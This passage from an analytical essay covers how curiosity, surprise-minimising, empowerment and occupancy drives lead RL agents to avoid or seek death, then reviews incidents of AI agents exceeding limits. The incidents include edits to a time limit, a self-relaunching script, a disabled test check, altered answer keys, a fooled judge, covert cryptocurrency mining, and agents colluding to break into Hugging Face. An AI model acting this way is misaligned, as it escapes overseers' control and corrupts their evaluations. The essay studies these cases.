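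In another experiment on *Montezuma's Revenge*, Badia and colleagues gave the agent hand-made features, including its position and the number of keys it held, and emptied its memory only after every third game. The agent learned to use the keys on different doors in each of the three games, because it had already used up the bonus for its earlier routes and had to go somewhere else to earn more. Its average score rose from 14,660 in the first game to 34,040 in the third.

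This schedule provides another way to test the restart explanation. If the return continued through death, a game over in the first or second game would send the agent back to an opening it still remembered, while after a game over in the third, everything would be new again. An agent that could tell which game it was in should then be most willing to die in the third. If the return stopped at every game over, this difference should disappear.

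### Saved states make death cheap

The memory can also change where the agent starts. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a method that keeps an archive of the distinct situations it has reached in a game and the route to each. At first the archive holds only the starting state. The program then repeatedly picks a situation from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, and takes random actions from there. *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that the return can be instant, because a simulator can save and restore its exact internal state.

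An agent that restarts from a saved state doesn't have to replay the opening after a failed attempt. In the worked example, restarting five steps away instead of 100 would cut the loss from 28.5 to about 2.2. Caution would then have little value at the edge of the explored area, and a risky jump would be worth trying many times.

This describes an agent that learns from a curiosity return and restarts from saved states. Go-Explore itself explores with random actions in this phase, so it has no learned response to death to measure. If the agent had to travel back to a saved state under its own control, dying on the way would still waste the attempt, so it should be careful until it arrives and take more risks after that.

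The table compares these designs. "Untested" means that no published test of the prediction has come to light.

| Design | What a restart is worth | Predicted attitude to death | Did anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same start, lifelong memory, non-episodic return (Burda and colleagues) | Less than carrying on in new territory | Avoids death when far from the familiar start | Partly: agents learned to survive, but the restart did not vary |
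| New level each time, lifelong memory, non-episodic return (Hafner) | More than staying in an explored level, until new levels also become familiar | Seeks death in an explored level, later becomes indifferent | **Untested**; achievement scores only |
| New maze each time, memory emptied, return apparently cut off (Badia and colleagues) | Nothing, because the return stops | Avoids death | Yes, as an observation: agents learned to avoid fatal walls |
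| Same start, memory emptied, return probably cut off, game score added (Stanton and Clune) | Nothing, if the return stops | Avoids death while tiles or points remain | **Untested**; game scores and exploration only |
| Same start, memory emptied, non-episodic return, no game score | More than staying in an explored level, however often the agent restarts | Seeks death each time it has explored the level | **Untested** |
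| Restart from a saved state near new territory, non-episodic return (a learning version of *Go-Explore*) | Almost as much as carrying on | Nearly indifferent at the edge of the explored area | **Untested** |

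## Survival behaviour from drives other than novelty

If the treatment of death explains much of the caution of curious agents, agents with quite different motives should also learn to stay alive. Agents given an intrinsic reward for familiarity, control or variety have all avoided falls, enemies or starvation without any task reward.

### Rewarding the familiar

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, turn curiosity nearly upside down. Their agent (the name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning") earns more in a state that resembles what it has already seen:

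$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_t}(s_t)$$

Here $p_{\theta_t}$ is a probability model of the states the agent has met so far in the current episode, and it starts afresh each episode. The policy receives the model's parameters as an input, so the agent can learn that a strange place will become familiar if it stays there.

In a quiet world such an agent could earn the maximum by doing nothing. Berseth and colleagues therefore chose worlds that become disordered unless someone intervenes. One was a small version of *Tetris*, with a board 4 cells wide and 10 high and pieces made of three squares. The model keeps, for each cell, the share of the time $\theta_i$ that a block has filled it, and the reward adds up the log-probabilities of all 40 cells:

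$$r = \sum_i \bigl[s_i \log\theta_i + (1-s_i)\log(1-\theta_i)\bigr]$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for a filled cell and 0 for an empty one. A cell that has been empty 90 per cent of the time costs the agent about 0.1 when it is empty again, but 2.3 when a block fills it.

A hypothetical example shows why this favours good play. Suppose one agent leaves a column empty, stacks the other three evenly to the top, loses and starts again. Its 30 changing cells range from almost always empty to almost always full, and once the model has settled, the agent receives a reward of about −15 per step. A second agent clears rows and never lets blocks rise above the bottom two rows. Even if each of those eight cells is full half the time, its reward is about −5.5 per step.

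The agent loses reward because the boards vary on the way to the top, not because it dies. When the blocks reach the top, the board empties, but the episode continues, the model keeps its memory, and later rewards still count toward the return. Berseth and colleagues report that an episode lasts up to 100 steps. Because this reward is never positive, a return that stopped at death would have given the agent a termination bias.

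After training, the agent played almost perfectly and did not die, matching an agent trained on the real *Tetris* reward. Two curiosity baselines, the 2017 forward-prediction bonus and random network distillation, got worse as training went on because they built more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing them. An agent has to keep the ball in play to see new patterns in *Breakout*, but in *Tetris* new patterns fill up the board. Restarting also does little to deter these agents from dying, since an empty board is only about ten pieces away from a full one.

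The other tests gave similar results. In a scenario from the shooting game *Doom*, enemies throw fireballs and the agent can only step left or right. The surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge almost as well as one trained on the task reward, while the curious agents again got worse. The test measured damage taken, which is only indirect evidence of longer survival. Berseth and colleagues also placed a simulated humanoid at the edge of a cliff, on a moving treadmill, and on a pedestal where boxes were thrown at it. In all three settings, surprise minimisation reduced the share of episodes in which the humanoid fell. Curious humanoids jumped off the cliff and rolled about on the treadmill, presumably because a falling body can end up in so many positions.

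These comparisons rest on five runs per method in the games and three with the humanoid. They also come from environments that become disordered whatever the agent does, which suits surprise minimisation but not novelty seeking. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the scenery changes only if the player moves forward, a surprise-minimising agent might well stand still at the start.

An agent that minimizes surprise can still explore. In a maze with pursuers, the SMiRL agent learned to search for doors that moved from episode to episode, accepting more surprise early on to reach a safe room. SMiRL can also work together with curiosity, because curiosity measures surprise against everything in training, while SMiRL measures it within one episode. Adding curiosity's forward-prediction bonus to SMiRL kept the humanoid on the treadmill for longer and sped up learning on the pedestal.

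### Keeping options open

*Empowerment* measures how much an agent could influence what it will later observe. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005, and *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, defines it as the capacity of the channel that runs from actions to later sensor readings:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits of information that the outcome $S'$ gives about the action $A$. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) uses empowerment as a motive, based on the idea that organisms act to maintain or increase it.

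If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. An agent that can move to four different squares has 2 bits of empowerment. A dead agent has 0 bits, because the outcome is the same whatever it tries. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) concludes that empowered agents should avoid death and any path likely to narrow their options later. It adds that behaviour depends strongly on how far ahead the agent looks.

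A cliff edge shows how strongly. Take an agent on a grid with four moves, and let the edge run along its right-hand side.

| Where the agent stands | Outcomes after one move | Empowerment | Outcomes after two moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 4 | 2 bits | 9 | 3.2 bits |
| At the edge | 4 (one of them fatal) | 2 bits | 7 (one of them fatal) | 2.8 bits |
| Over the edge | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

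Death counts as an outcome like any other, so an agent that looks one move ahead has no reason to prefer open ground to the edge. It would not step off, because no further outcomes are available after death, but it might stand where a gust could push it over. Looking two moves ahead is enough to make it move away from the edge.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a way to pay out empowerment step by step. A second network $q$ guesses which action led from one state to the next, and the agent receives

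$$r_t = \log q(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where π is its policy. If a living agent picks evenly among four moves and the outcome gives the move away, it earns 2 bits. If it is dead, the network can only guess at one in four, the two terms cancel and the reward is zero.

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, compared empowerment with a drive they proposed, using two small environments. In the first, a grid of four rooms, each step used energy and an agent without energy died. The empowered agent stood in the middle of a room, where it could reach the most squares, and moved to the food when its energy ran low, alternating between the two places indefinitely. In the second, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and a run ended if the pole tipped more than 36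 degrees or the cart hit the border. The empowered agent kept the pole near upright, where a small push either way leads to very different futures.

Upright is also the safest position for the pole, so the cart experiment cannot show whether an agent seeks control or survival. The trips to the food are better evidence of a drive for control, because food gives no control in itself and the agent went there only when starvation threatened the control it had.

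### Occupying as many futures as possible

The rival drive is the *maximum occupancy principle*. An agent that follows it tries to keep its future as varied as possible, in what it does and in what happens to it. The measure of variety is entropy, written $H$. The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bigl(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\bigr)\right],$$

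where α weights the variety of actions and β the unpredictability of the next state. SMiRL lowers the entropy of the states that an agent visits, so on that score the two drives are opposites.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues model death as an *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave and where its only action is to stay. Both entropies are zero there. The researchers write that the framework therefore contains a "survival instinct".

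That instinct grows stronger as γ rises. With nine moves always open, α set to 1 and β set to zero, each step of life is worth ln 9, or about 2.2. At γ = 0.99 that adds up to 220, and an agent that dies loses all of it. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V(s')/\alpha}$. If one of the nine moves is fatal and the other eight lead to open ground, a very short-sighted agent with γ = 0.5 makes the fatal move about once in 73 tries. An agent with γ = 0.9 makes it about once in three billion.

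In the four rooms, an agent that walked at random died before it had seen much of the grid. The occupancy agent moved through all four rooms while it had enough energy and went almost straight to food when its energy ran low. In another world, the agent was a mouse that shared the space with a cat, a food source and a refuge. The mouse often teased the cat and then led it around an obstacle to clear the way to the food. A simulated four-legged robot learned to stay on its feet, walk, jump and spin, although its designers specified only that falling or rising too high counted as death.

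The most informative comparison is with an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 when dead, as in the constant-bonus test. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave this agent enough random actions to match the average lifetime of the occupancy agent. Random actions usually shorten life, so without them it would probably have lived at least as long as the occupancy agent. The mouse with the constant reward circled the obstacle clockwise 90 per cent of the time, whereas the occupancy mouse went both ways about equally. On the cart, the constant-reward agent held the pole nearly still, while the occupancy agent swung it about. The entropy reward made behaviour more varied but was not needed for survival.

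A change to the formula makes the source of the survival instinct plainer still. Many algorithms measure how far a policy departs from a uniform choice instead of measuring its entropy directly. That gives a reward of

$$H(A \mid s) - \ln |\mathcal{A}(s)|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}(s)|$ is the number of available actions. The best a living agent can now earn is zero, which is also what a dead one earns. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that such an agent walks at random whether or not the world contains deadly states. When all nine moves are open, the change only subtracts 2.2 from every living step, and the fear of death is gone.

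If the return had been non-episodic, with a restart after death, the same subtraction would have changed nothing. Treating death as an absorbing state with a value of zero has the same effect on the return as ending it at death. The survival instinct in this theory is therefore the survival bias of an episodic return, with action entropy as the positive reward.

### Would a physical death attract such an agent?

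Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that real death is not a quiet state. When an organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, and its matter drifts towards thermal equilibrium, where entropy is highest. An agent that maximizes entropy should therefore find death attractive. Kiefer argues that such an agent avoids death only if it already has a distinction between itself and its environment, and that the experiments supply this distinction by dividing the world into actions and states.

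How much disorder would be enough? If death brings an entropy of $H_{\text{dead}}$ a step and life an entropy of $H_{\text{alive}}$, staying dead for ever is worth more than living when

$$\beta\,(H_{\text{dead}} - H_{\text{alive}}) > \alpha\, H(A).$$

With α and β both 1 and nine equally likely moves, the difference has to exceed 2.2, which means death would have to lead to more than nine times as many equally likely next states as life does. Whether a decaying body exceeds that threshold depends on how finely the model describes it. If a state includes only position and energy, a corpse is very predictable. If it includes the motion of every molecule, both the corpse and the living body have enormous entropy.

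The original formula allows a partial reply to Kiefer. As Kiefer points out, most of the experiments set β to zero, so the agent ignores disorder in the world and values only the variety of its own actions. A corpse has no such variety, however disordered its molecules are. This protects the published results, but Kiefer's main point still holds, because the designers decided what counts as an action and that a dead agent has only one.

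There is also limited experimental evidence that seeking unpredictability can endanger an agent. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made half of the cart's track unreliable, so that pushes sometimes failed. Agents with a larger β spent more time in that half, and for some settings this significantly cut their life expectancy. They did not seek death, but they tolerated a higher risk of it in exchange for unpredictability, much like the information-gain agents that slid into lava while studying ice.

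The objection does not apply to empowerment, which depends on the difference between how unpredictable outcomes are overall and how unpredictable they are given the action. Disorder that no action can influence adds equally to both, so it cancels out. A dissolving agent controls nothing, so its empowerment is zero in either picture of death. Setting β below zero moves the occupancy principle in the same direction, since the agent then prefers predictable results, though Kiefer considers this a departure from the spirit of the theory.

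### How the drives fail and combine

Belikov's September 2026 agenda focuses more on stagnation than on death. It contains proposals but no results. Belikov's main worry is that agents will end up "camping on a toy". An empowerment-driven agent may spend its life flipping a switch with many settings, because the switch is easy to control and always responds. A prediction-error agent may likewise keep watching a noisy television, because it can never predict the noise. Belikov thinks that no information-based reward is likely to solve this problem, and that the solution has to come from the environment.

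The proposed remedy is hunger. Every action uses energy, and as energy falls the agent's movements become weaker and more erratic:

$$a_{\text{effective}} = m(e_t)\,a_t + \sigma(e_t)\,\epsilon_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the energy level, $m$ scales the movement down, and σ scales up the random noise $\epsilon_t$. Food restores energy but carries no reward of its own. Suppose that in a simple version with four moves, low energy replaces the chosen move with a random one half the time. Empowerment then drops from 2 bits to about 0.45. This gives the agent a reason to leave the toy and eat long before it starves, even if the designer doesn't include death. The agent loses control gradually, whereas entering an absorbing state cuts empowerment to zero at once.

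Belikov proposes to test this in a world of predators and prey, with toys and noise sources as temptations. One planned control condition removes the effect of energy on movement. If agents still kept their energy up, something other than the threat to their control would be motivating them to eat. Belikov also warns that an agent may chase prey because moving prey is interesting in itself. The same ambiguity arises in *Breakout*.

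According to the agenda, one drive can also make up for the weaknesses of another. Novelty can push an agent out of a small region that it controls perfectly, and learning progress can pull it away from noise. The treadmill result supports this for one pair of drives. Other agents can also help by disturbing a niche that an agent has settled into, but they may instead divide the toys among themselves, or exchange arbitrary messages because a predictable reply is itself a form of control. Belikov adds that agents can still exhaust a fixed combination of rewards and then cycle through what they already know.

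### One drive, several deaths

Familiarity, control and variety are very different motives, but each can lead an agent to survive. Whether it does depends in large part on how the designers model death. The table applies each formula to three such models. Apart from the cases already described, its entries are predictions rather than results.

| Drive | Death as a frozen state | Death as lasting disorder | Death as a restart |
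|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-prediction curiosity | Avoids it: the bonus fades to zero | Drawn to it: the errors never end | Depends on how new the start is |
| Surprise minimisation | Drawn to it if life is noisy | Avoids it | Indifferent to the restart, but avoids unusual states that lead to it |
| Empowerment | Avoids it: no control | Avoids it: no control | Little to lose: control returns |
| Maximum occupancy, β = 0 | Avoids it: no choice of action | Avoids it: no choice of action | Little to lose: choices return |
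| Maximum occupancy, β > 0 | Avoids it | Drawn to it if the disorder is great enough | Little to lose |

SMiRL can reward death when the screen freezes afterwards. Suppose a living agent sees 100 different screens equally often, for a reward of about −4.6 per step, then dies after 100 steps and sees only black. The black screen is unfamiliar at first, but its reward rises to −2.4 by the tenth step and −0.1 by the nine-hundredth. By the same formula, the agent that never died in *Tetris* would get more reward in this world by dying. Dying in *Tetris* didn't lead to a frozen screen, because every death returned the agent to a falling piece.

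## Research agents that gave themselves more time or resources

All the drives discussed so far act through training. A language model can also pursue novelty because a prompt tells it to, and people often cite one such system as having prolonged its own run. In 2024, a research agent told to come up with new ideas hit a two-hour limit on its experiments and edited its code to allow four hours. This resembles a curious agent keeping its game going, but the comparison holds only if the search for novelty led to the edit.

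### Where novelty enters The AI Scientist

The agent was The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe a pipeline that starts from a small machine-learning program, called a template, and produces complete research papers for less than $15 each. It has three stages:

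1. **Ideas.** A prompt tells a language model to act as an ambitious PhD student and propose the next research idea, given the template and the ideas already in an archive. The model rates each idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It then searches an academic database for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that overlap too much with published work.
2. **Experiments.** A coding assistant called Aider, which lets a language model edit files, plans up to five experiments and changes the template's experiment file to carry them out. The pipeline runs the file after each change. An experiment may take up to 7,200 seconds, or two hours. If it crashes or runs out of time, the pipeline returns the error to Aider to fix, for up to four attempts.
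3. **Writing.** Aider fills in a blank conference paper section by section, using its notes and plots. Another language model then reviews the result.

In the first stage, the system asks the model for novel ideas, has it score the novelty of its own ideas, and then filters them for novelty. The Atari experiments instead used a curiosity bonus in training. Lu and colleagues used four existing language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and describe no further training of them. The archive can add the reviewer's scores for earlier ideas to later prompts, which lets the system build on its own work without changing the models.

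The return-based explanation for death avoidance in games therefore doesn't apply to this agent. It had no return for a time-out to reduce, and no value function that could learn to treat the end of a run as a loss. Any tendency to keep experiments going must have come from the prompts or from what the models had learned before Lu and colleagues used them.

The novelty filter was also lenient. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced the best papers, 146 of 154 ideas passed the literature check. In one published run, the researchers' seed idea had a novelty score of 4, and the model gave its own first four ideas 7, 8, 8 and 9. Far more ideas failed in the next stage, where only 83 of the 146 led to successful experiments. The incidents happened in that stage, as the system tried to get its code to run.

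### A runaway script, a full disk and a longer time limit

In one run, the agent edited the experiment file so that it launched itself again. Each copy launched another, and the number of running processes grew until someone had to step in. The agent wrote in a note that the change was meant to start the next experiment automatically when the current one finished.

In another run, the agent changed the code to save a checkpoint, a stored copy of the network, after every training step. Researchers normally save checkpoints only occasionally. The copies took up nearly a terabyte. An ordinary experiment can use this much storage. For example, a hypothetical small network with ten million parameters would need about 40 megabytes per copy, so 25,000 training steps would fill a terabyte.

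The time-limit edits attracted the most attention. Lu and colleagues report that when experiments exceeded the time limit, the agent sometimes tried to extend it instead of making the code faster. In one log, the agent wrote that a run had timed out after 7,200 seconds and proposed either raising the limit or adding a way to handle time-outs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, shows an edit changing the limit from two hours to four. The researchers describe these edits only as attempts and do not report whether the agent gained any time from them.

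Lu and colleagues do not give frequencies either. They write that the edits happened "in some cases", and the system could produce hundreds of papers in a week. Without a count, nobody can work out how often a time-out led to an edit, or whether some of the four models did this more than others.

Accounts also differ on how well the researchers contained the system. In 2024, Lu and colleagues wrote that it had "minimal direct sandboxing" (a sandbox is an environment that restricts what a program can reach). They recommended strict sandboxing, with limits on storage and internet access. Two years later, the developers told Dharna and colleagues that the code had run in a "controlled sandbox". The earlier description is probably more reliable, because the researchers wrote it soon after the events and it reflects less well on them.

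### Resource-seeking or debugging?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, interpreted the incidents as an agent acquiring more computing time, storage and copies of itself to write a paper. He saw this as an example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful, including resources and their own continued operation. He also welcomed it as a harmless early example of a problem that could become serious.

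On this reading, novelty is only incidental, because any demanding goal would give an agent a reason to want more time. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated reviewer's scores for a later version of the system rose as the researchers allowed more experimental steps per paper. An agent that aimed to write better papers would therefore have benefited from extending its limits.

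Several readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed with him. The commenter nostalgebraist wrote the most detailed reply, after comparing the incidents with the published code and prompts.

Sakana AI announced that the agent was modifying "its own execution script". According to nostalgebraist, the agent was editing the experiment file, as it had been prompted to do, and not the separate program that runs the experiments. First-hand evidence supports this. Lu and colleagues write that the relaunching code was in the experiment file, and the same file appears in the time-out log as the one to change.

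The relaunch may have come from a misreading of the coding prompt. In it, the researchers wrote that "we will run the command" after each change, then added in capital letters that the proposed change must use this command format. They meant that the edited file had to work with their command. A model could easily take this to mean that its change should include the command, and the agent's note about automatically starting the next experiment fits that interpretation.

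The published coding prompt does not mention a time limit, so the agent had no clear reason to treat the limit differently from any other number in the file. The checkpoints were, in nostalgebraist's view, plain waste. The agent used up storage for no purpose, which a resource-seeking agent would not be expected to do.

Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes Jimmy Koppel, who explained that Aider shows a language model an error and asks for a fix, so when the error is a time-out, removing the time-out is an obvious answer. The pipeline Lu and colleagues describe did return time-outs to Aider for repair. Another commenter compared the agent to a junior engineer who gets a failing test to pass by changing the test.

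These explanations are incomplete, because Nostalgebraist could not match the published screenshots to any of the released logs, and the time-limit edit seems to come from an earlier version of the code in which the limit worked differently. That version could have included a warning that is absent from the later code.

The published prompts also contain two statements that come close to being rules. The prompt for generating ideas includes the warning that "you will not have access to any additional resources or datasets", and the coding prompt caps the number of runs, at five in the final settings. The warning about resources appears in a different stage, where it helps the model choose a feasible project. A script that relaunches itself endlessly exceeds any cap on runs, but the agent's note suggests that it meant to start the next planned run, not to get extra ones. Neither statement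 prohibited changing the time limit.

Another episode suggests that the agent was simply fixing whatever stopped its code from running. Lu and colleagues forgot to create a results folder in one of their templates. In every run that produced a paper, the agent noticed the mistake and corrected it. The researchers list this as a benefit of having few guardrails, but the agent did much the same thing when it extended the time limit. In both cases, it changed something outside the experiment itself that was stopping the code.

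An agent that seeks more time should sometimes raise its time limit even when its experiments are running comfortably within it, whereas an agent that repairs errors should change the limit only after the limit causes an error. Lu and colleagues mention edits only after experiments had run over, which favours the repair explanation. However, they do not report checking the other runs, so the evidence is limited.

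A time-out also set the agent back much less than death sets back a player in a game. It used up one attempt, and the agent could then try again with its notes and history intact. With five experiments, four attempts at each and two hours per attempt, the agent could use up to 40 hours of running time on one idea without exceeding any limit.

### Whether the motive matters

The commenter who compared the agent to a junior engineer added that its motive may not matter, because an agent that treats a deliberate barrier as just another obstacle to finishing its task has still done something people did not want. Lu and colleagues describe the behaviour as creative, but they also write that getting round an experimenter's constraints has implications for safety.

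This is right about safety, because a runaway script can bring down a computer whether the model that wrote it was seeking resources or had misread an instruction. A system that runs model-written code therefore needs limits that the code cannot change.

But the motive matters for predicting what the agent will do next. An agent that only repairs errors should stop editing the time limit once its prompt explains that the limit is fixed, because the only repair left is to speed up the code. An agent that is trying to get more time might look for another way to get it. Lu and colleagues could have tested this by adding a sentence about the fixed limit to the coding prompt and comparing the edits, but they do not report doing so.

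Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts Koppel's explanation, which involves an error message and a request to fix it, but still finds it unsettling. People once expected an AI that edited its own code to remove restrictions to be a clear warning sign. When it happened, it was a predictable result of how the system worked. Alexander worries that every alarming behaviour will look equally ordinary once someone explains the mechanism, so nothing will ever count as a warning. His worry is a good reason not to dismiss the incidents, but it has no bearing on whether novelty caused them, and Koppel's explanation can be correct even though it is mundane.

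### Safe execution in the journal version

The journal version appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. It keeps the 7,200-second limit for experiments that start from a template, and the loop in which Aider receives an error message and writes a fix. It adds a second version of the system, which writes its own starting code and explores several experiments in parallel. Each of these experiments may run for up to an hour, and the system deliberately spends part of its effort repairing failed ones.

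Neither the main article nor its methods section mentions the relaunching script, the full disk or the time-limit edits, or discusses sandboxing. Lu and colleagues list dangerous experiments among their ethical concerns and write that more research is needed to make sure open-ended exploratory AI "proceeds safely and in alignment with human values".

The omission makes it hard to tell whether the behaviour continued. The second version uses newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which might follow the intent of a time limit more reliably or might be better at getting round it. The developers told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts are easy to spot and patch at current levels of ability. This is reassuring about the attempts they spotted, but without counts from the newer system, we can't tell how many there were.

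### Other systems that search for novelty

If a search for novelty makes agents extend their limits, other systems built for open-ended discovery should do the same. Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft*, is a good candidate because its instructions put even more weight on novelty. In *Voyager* (2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues describe how GPT-4 sets itself one task after another with the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible. They call this a form of novelty search entirely within the prompt. For each task, GPT-4 writes a short program, revises it in response to any errors, and saves it for later if it works. As with The AI Scientist, the researchers did not train the language model themselves.

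Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents of its kind. The Voyager paper reports nothing like The AI Scientist's time-limit edits, even though Voyager also received error messages and tried to fix them. One likely reason is that Voyager had less opportunity, since its programs controlled a game character, whereas The AI Scientist was editing the file that apparently contained its time limit. The absence of a report is weak evidence, but it suggests that what an agent can edit matters more than how strongly its prompt asks for novelty.

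In the Darwin Gödel Machine, novelty influences the search without being part of the agent's task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start with a coding agent that modifies its own code, test each new version on programming problems, and keep the working versions in an archive. The underlying language model stays fixed. When the system chooses a version to modify next, it favours those with high test scores and multiplies each one's weight by

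$$\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $n$ is the number of working offspring that the version already has. A version with no offspring keeps its full weight, one with a single offspring keeps half, and one with nine keeps a tenth. This works much like a visit-count bonus, but it only affects which version the system picks. It does not reward the coding agent for doing anything new.

The agents improved from solving 20 per cent of the problems on one programming benchmark to 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues ran them in sandboxes with time limits, and did not report any agent getting around either. But the researchers caught one agent cheating on a different test, which measured whether agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. It got a perfect score by disabling part of the check, despite instructions to leave that part alone.

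This is clearer misconduct than anything on record for The AI Scientist, because the agent broke an explicit rule. However, it gained a better score by doing so, not more time or a new experience. The bonus for having few offspring may have helped the search reach that version of the agent, but the incentive to cheat came from the test score.

Rainbow Teaming is a better case for separating novelty from score, because its designers changed how it scored prompts but still had it search for diverse ones. The system evolves prompts that get a language model to produce unsafe answers, and keeps a deliberately diverse archive of them. Its first version ranked prompts by how likely the answer was to be unsafe, as estimated by a second model acting as judge. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search ended up finding prompts that made the judge label safe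 answers as unsafe, so the archive filled with prompts that didn't work.

The researchers replaced the numerical score with a judge that compared answers, which was harder to fool. The system still searched for diverse prompts, so this suggests the scoring method was the main weakness. That search may still have contributed by producing strange text that the first judge could not classify.

### Similar behaviour without a novelty goal

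Agents have also gone beyond what their designers intended without being asked to do anything new. Astral Codex Ten describes a test in which OpenAI asked its model o1 to break into a protected file, but a fault in the set-up had made the file unreachable. The model found a weakness in the surrounding test system and used it to obtain the file's contents.

OpenAI judged the behaviour benign, but wrote that it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. The behaviour began with an obstacle to the task, as the time-limit edits did. Alexander points out that the evaluators had asked for hacking and forgotten to exclude their own system, so the model did not break a stated rule.

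Researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a controller to keep hot plasma stable inside a fusion reactor by adjusting magnetic coils. The controller succeeded partly by using coils meant for a different purpose, because they helped with the task and nothing in its training discouraged their use. This put so much strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. Martin Riedmiller, who helped to lead the work, said a human engineer would have known to leave those coils alone. The team retrained the controller without access to them, and it still kept the plasma stable.

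Google DeepMind's FunSearch asks a language model to write programs that solve a mathematical problem, scores them automatically and uses the best ones as the basis for more. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs altered the stored answer used to check their results. The researchers hoped for new mathematics, but the system selected programs by their score, and altering the answer was one way to raise it.

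Alibaba's ROME agent came closest to taking resources in the ordinary sense. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a firewall raised alarms about traffic from Alibaba's servers while the company's researchers were training ROME by reinforcement learning to carry out tasks with software tools. They traced the traffic to the agent, which had diverted some of the computing power to mining cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside machine, although none of its tasks called for either.

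The researchers regard this as a side effect of optimising an agent that can use tools freely, and they describe no reward for novelty. The incident is also an imperfect example of instrumental resource-seeking, because it is hard to see how mining would have helped ROME with its tasks. Random exploration during training might explain how the behaviour first appeared, but a curiosity bonus would give novelty a much larger role.

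A much more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

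Of these cases, this one looks most like curiosity because the agents were seeking information, although information about a scoring program is useful to any agent trying to score well, even one with no curiosity bonus. Researchers could distinguish the two motives by giving agents a full description of the scoring program at the start. Agents interested only in their score would then have less reason to search, while agents drawn to novelty would have as much reason as before to explore everything else within reach.

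### Whether novelty was the cause

The evidence does not support the idea that a novelty goal caused these incidents. Agents took extra resources or interfered with tests even when their designers had not asked for novelty, so a novelty goal is not necessary for such behaviour. Voyager had one of the strongest novelty goals and apparently did nothing similar. In The AI Scientist, the novelty check ended before coding began, and the agent edited the time limits in direct response to error messages that the system had asked it to resolve.

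Novelty may still have contributed indirectly. Unusual experiments are harder to plan and may take longer to run than routine ones, so an agent that looks for new ideas could hit its time limit more often. Suppose that 10 per cent of routine experiments and 30 per cent of unusual ones time out, and that the agent edits the limit after one time-out in twenty. The search for novelty would then triple the share of experiments with an edit, from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, without making the agent any more inclined to extend its limits.

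A controlled experiment could measure both effects. Researchers would give the same coding agent a set of routine ideas and a set of unusual ones, with and without an instruction that the time limit is fixed, and count the edits per time-out. No such experiment seems to have been published. The known cases were noticed because they were striking, so comparing them cannot show how often such behaviour occurs with or without a novelty goal.

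We can also learn little from these cases about why curious agents survive in games. None of the language models in these systems received a curiosity bonus, and none had to weigh continuing against a restart in familiar surroundings. They also weren't threatened with being switched off, as models are in tests of shutdown resistance.

| System | What it was trained or prompted to do | What it took or changed | Did a rule forbid it? | Part played by novelty |
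|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Prompted to propose new research ideas, run experiments and write papers | Tried to extend its time limit; launched copies of a script; filled nearly a terabyte | No known rule on time or storage; the prompt capped the number of runs | Filtered ideas before the coding began; perhaps led to longer experiments |
| Voyager | Prompted to discover diverse things in *Minecraft* | Nothing reported | – | Central to its instructions |
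| Darwin Gödel Machine | Prompted to improve its own code, with selection by test score | Disabled part of a check; no extra time or computing power reported | Yes | Helped to choose which version to modify |
| Rainbow Teaming | Searched for diverse prompts that produce unsafe answers | Fooled the judge that scored it | No rule reported | Central to the search, but changing the judge made it harder to fool |
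| OpenAI's o1 | Prompted to break into a protected file | Access to the surrounding test system | Not explicitly | None |
| Fusion controller | Trained to keep plasma stable | Used coils meant for another purpose | Not during training | None reported |
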